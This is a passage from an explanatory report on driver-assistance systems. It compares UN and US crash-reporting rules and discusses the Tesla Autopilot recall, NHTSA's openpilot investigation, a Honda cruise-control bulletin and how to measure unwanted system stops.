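The interviews can't show how common each reason is, because Nordhoff and De Winter recruited people through online Tesla forums, and 91 per cent were men and 30 per cent were engineers. Each reason in their list came up at least five times, which is enough to show that it exists. A manufacturer could get better numbers by using its phone app to ask owners shortly after a drive why they took over, with four or five answers to choose from. It should not ask during the drive, when the driver has just taken over and needs to watch the road.

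Drivers take over for different reasons, which makes the takeover rate hard to interpret. The rate can fall because the system has improved, because drivers have become less wary of it, or because the most annoyed drivers have stopped using it.

### What manufacturers must report after sale

Regulators need to know about crashes that happen just after a system has stopped assisting, and they have to decide how far back from each crash to look. The United Nations and the United States have set different limits.

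| | UN Regulation 171, 2024 text | US crash-reporting order, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The crash counts if | The system was on, or had been within the last 5 s | The system was active at any time in the last 30 s |
| Severity | An injury needing medical assistance, or airbags or similar protection set off in the assisted car | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag set off in any vehicle involved, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit |
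| Deadline | As soon as practical | Five calendar days after the company hears of it |
| Regular statistics | Once a year, including distance driven | None |
| Who sees the reports | The approval authority | The public, with some details removed |

Five seconds is short, because non-urgent takeovers can take five times as long and about a quarter of the closing conflicts in ADAS-TO were not over within five seconds. But the UN rule counts a system in stand-by as "on", so if the system goes into stand-by at the end of the lane markings and the driver crashes a minute later, the manufacturer still has to report the crash.

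The limit matters when the system is fully off, either because the driver pressed the off button or the whole system failed. A crash six seconds after a total failure would fall outside the rule, even though an authority should hear about it. The rule is even less clear because UNECE's definition of a safety-critical occurrence requires the system to be on at the time of the collision. Manufacturers should report these crashes anyway.

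After the first notification, the manufacturer has to investigate whether the system played a part and, if it probably did, tell the authority what it intends to change. If a remedy is needed, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries. The yearly report must include the distance driven with the system active, how often the system had to respond to an unavailable driver, and how often it deactivated itself, with separate counts for detected failures, exceeded boundaries and other causes. These figures are useful for finding unwanted stops, but the report doesn't have to include takeovers by the driver or what happened in the seconds after a deactivation.

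In the United States, NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs for three years from April 2025. It covers a Level 2 crash if the system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. At 120 km/h, a car travels one kilometre in 30 seconds. A crash therefore still appears in the data if the system switched itself off one second before the impact. It also appears if the driver only tried to switch the system on during that time.

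In its May notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form and announced plans to turn it into a regulation. It defended the 30 seconds as allowing for the time a handover takes and for possible mode confusion. This is a good choice for an early-warning system, where missing a relevant crash is worse than collecting an irrelevant one. It also means that the system did not necessarily cause a reported crash, since the driver may have been steering by herself for 25 seconds.

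The order also has gaps. Consumer Reports noted in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the 2025 version no longer requires companies to report a Level 2 crash just because a car was towed away. Some crashes that wreck a car without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital therefore go unreported. Companies also only have to report crashes they hear about, so a manufacturer whose cars send it data after every impact tends to report more crashes than one whose cars don't.

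NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year from 43 companies. Under the order, it does not collect data on distance driven, and it warns that the reports are not designed for comparing systems. A ranking of manufacturers by reported crashes mostly reflects how many cars they have sold, how much people use the systems, and how well the cars transmit crash data.

### When the assistance carries on for too long

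A system can fail to stop because the driver's command gets lost, as with the Fiat Chrysler cruise control that drivers could not cancel. Perhaps more often, the driver isn't watching and never gives the command, so the system keeps running.

In December 2023, Tesla issued recall 23V-838, which covered all its models with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving the system since 2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be noticeable or extensive enough to keep drivers from misusing it. Tesla promised software changes to fix this.

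The usual measure of a recall's success is the share of vehicles remedied. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts this at 98.8 per cent, or 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, which shows only that the new software reached the cars. In April 2024, the month it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), cars that already had the update had been involved in at least 20 crashes. NHTSA had also tested the warnings with the camera covered, and could not find any difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The second finding is stronger evidence, because 20 crashes among two million cars are hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars had driven and how many crashes there would have been without the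 update. Tesla could have run a test with a covered camera before releasing the update.

openpilot, the system behind the ADAS-TO recordings, is now under investigation as well. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that cars running it hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others. NHTSA opened the case on 21 September and estimates that it concerns 30,000 devices. Its early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

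As far as anyone has reported, pressing the brake pedal would have ended openpilot's control in all five cases. openpilot's gate is built to guarantee that, but it helps little if the driver doesn't brake. comma.ai advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have", while its terms require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. This mismatch makes it harder to blame inattentive drivers alone.

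NHTSA learned of the crashes from reports under its order, a consumer complaint and enquiries with the police. Lambert found four of the five in the public data. After a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026, in which a car hit a stopped emergency vehicle, comma.ai reported that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. If so, investigators have to work out which version of the code was in control, which they rarely need to do with a factory system.

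### When the assistance stops without being asked

Unwanted stops attract less attention because most irritate the driver without causing a crash. In April 2026, Honda revised a service bulletin, a set of repair instructions for dealers, about adaptive cruise control that could cancel unexpectedly in CR-Vs from the 2023 to 2026 model years. Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Cancellation While Driving (P2583-76)* (2026) tells mechanics to look for a stored fault code and, if they find it, update the software, a job that takes 24 minutes.

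When the fault occurs, the display may tell the driver to clean the radar. The remedy is a software update, so cleaning the radar wastes the driver's time, and she may ignore the message when the radar really is dirty. A message such as "Cruise control off: system fault" would be less specific but more accurate.

Like a deliberate cancellation, this is most dangerous when the car is braking towards a queue, but here the driver has no reason to expect it. The software Honda updates is labelled for both cruise control and collision-mitigation braking, so a designer would also want to know whether emergency braking pauses at the same time, which the bulletin doesn't cover.

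A bulletin is a weaker remedy than a recall because it mainly helps owners who complain to a dealer, whereas a recall requires the manufacturer to notify owners. A bulletin may be reasonable for a fault that rarely leads to harm, but somebody has to check that the harm is rare. Under the US order, an unexpected cancellation would be reported only if a serious crash followed within 30 seconds. The yearly UN report would count the cancellation itself, provided the cruise control was part of a Level 2 system.

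Manufacturers have to track both needless stops and missed cases of inattention, because reducing one often increases the other. Suppose drivers become dangerously inattentive once in 1,000 hours, and the monitoring camera wrongly flags an attentive driver once in 100 hours. A system that ends its assistance at every flag would then make ten needless stops for every useful one. If the manufacturer makes the camera more tolerant, drivers will complain less, but the camera may also catch fewer drivers who are asleep.

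For each stop, the car should record who or what started it, what the function was doing at the time, and where the driver's hands and eyes were. It should also record the next ten seconds, including the lowest time to collision and whether emergency braking activated. The manufacturer can then report two rates per million kilometres of assisted driving, one for unwanted stops and one for cases where the assistance continued although the driver was not watching. If an update improves one rate, the manufacturer should check the other before counting the update as a success.
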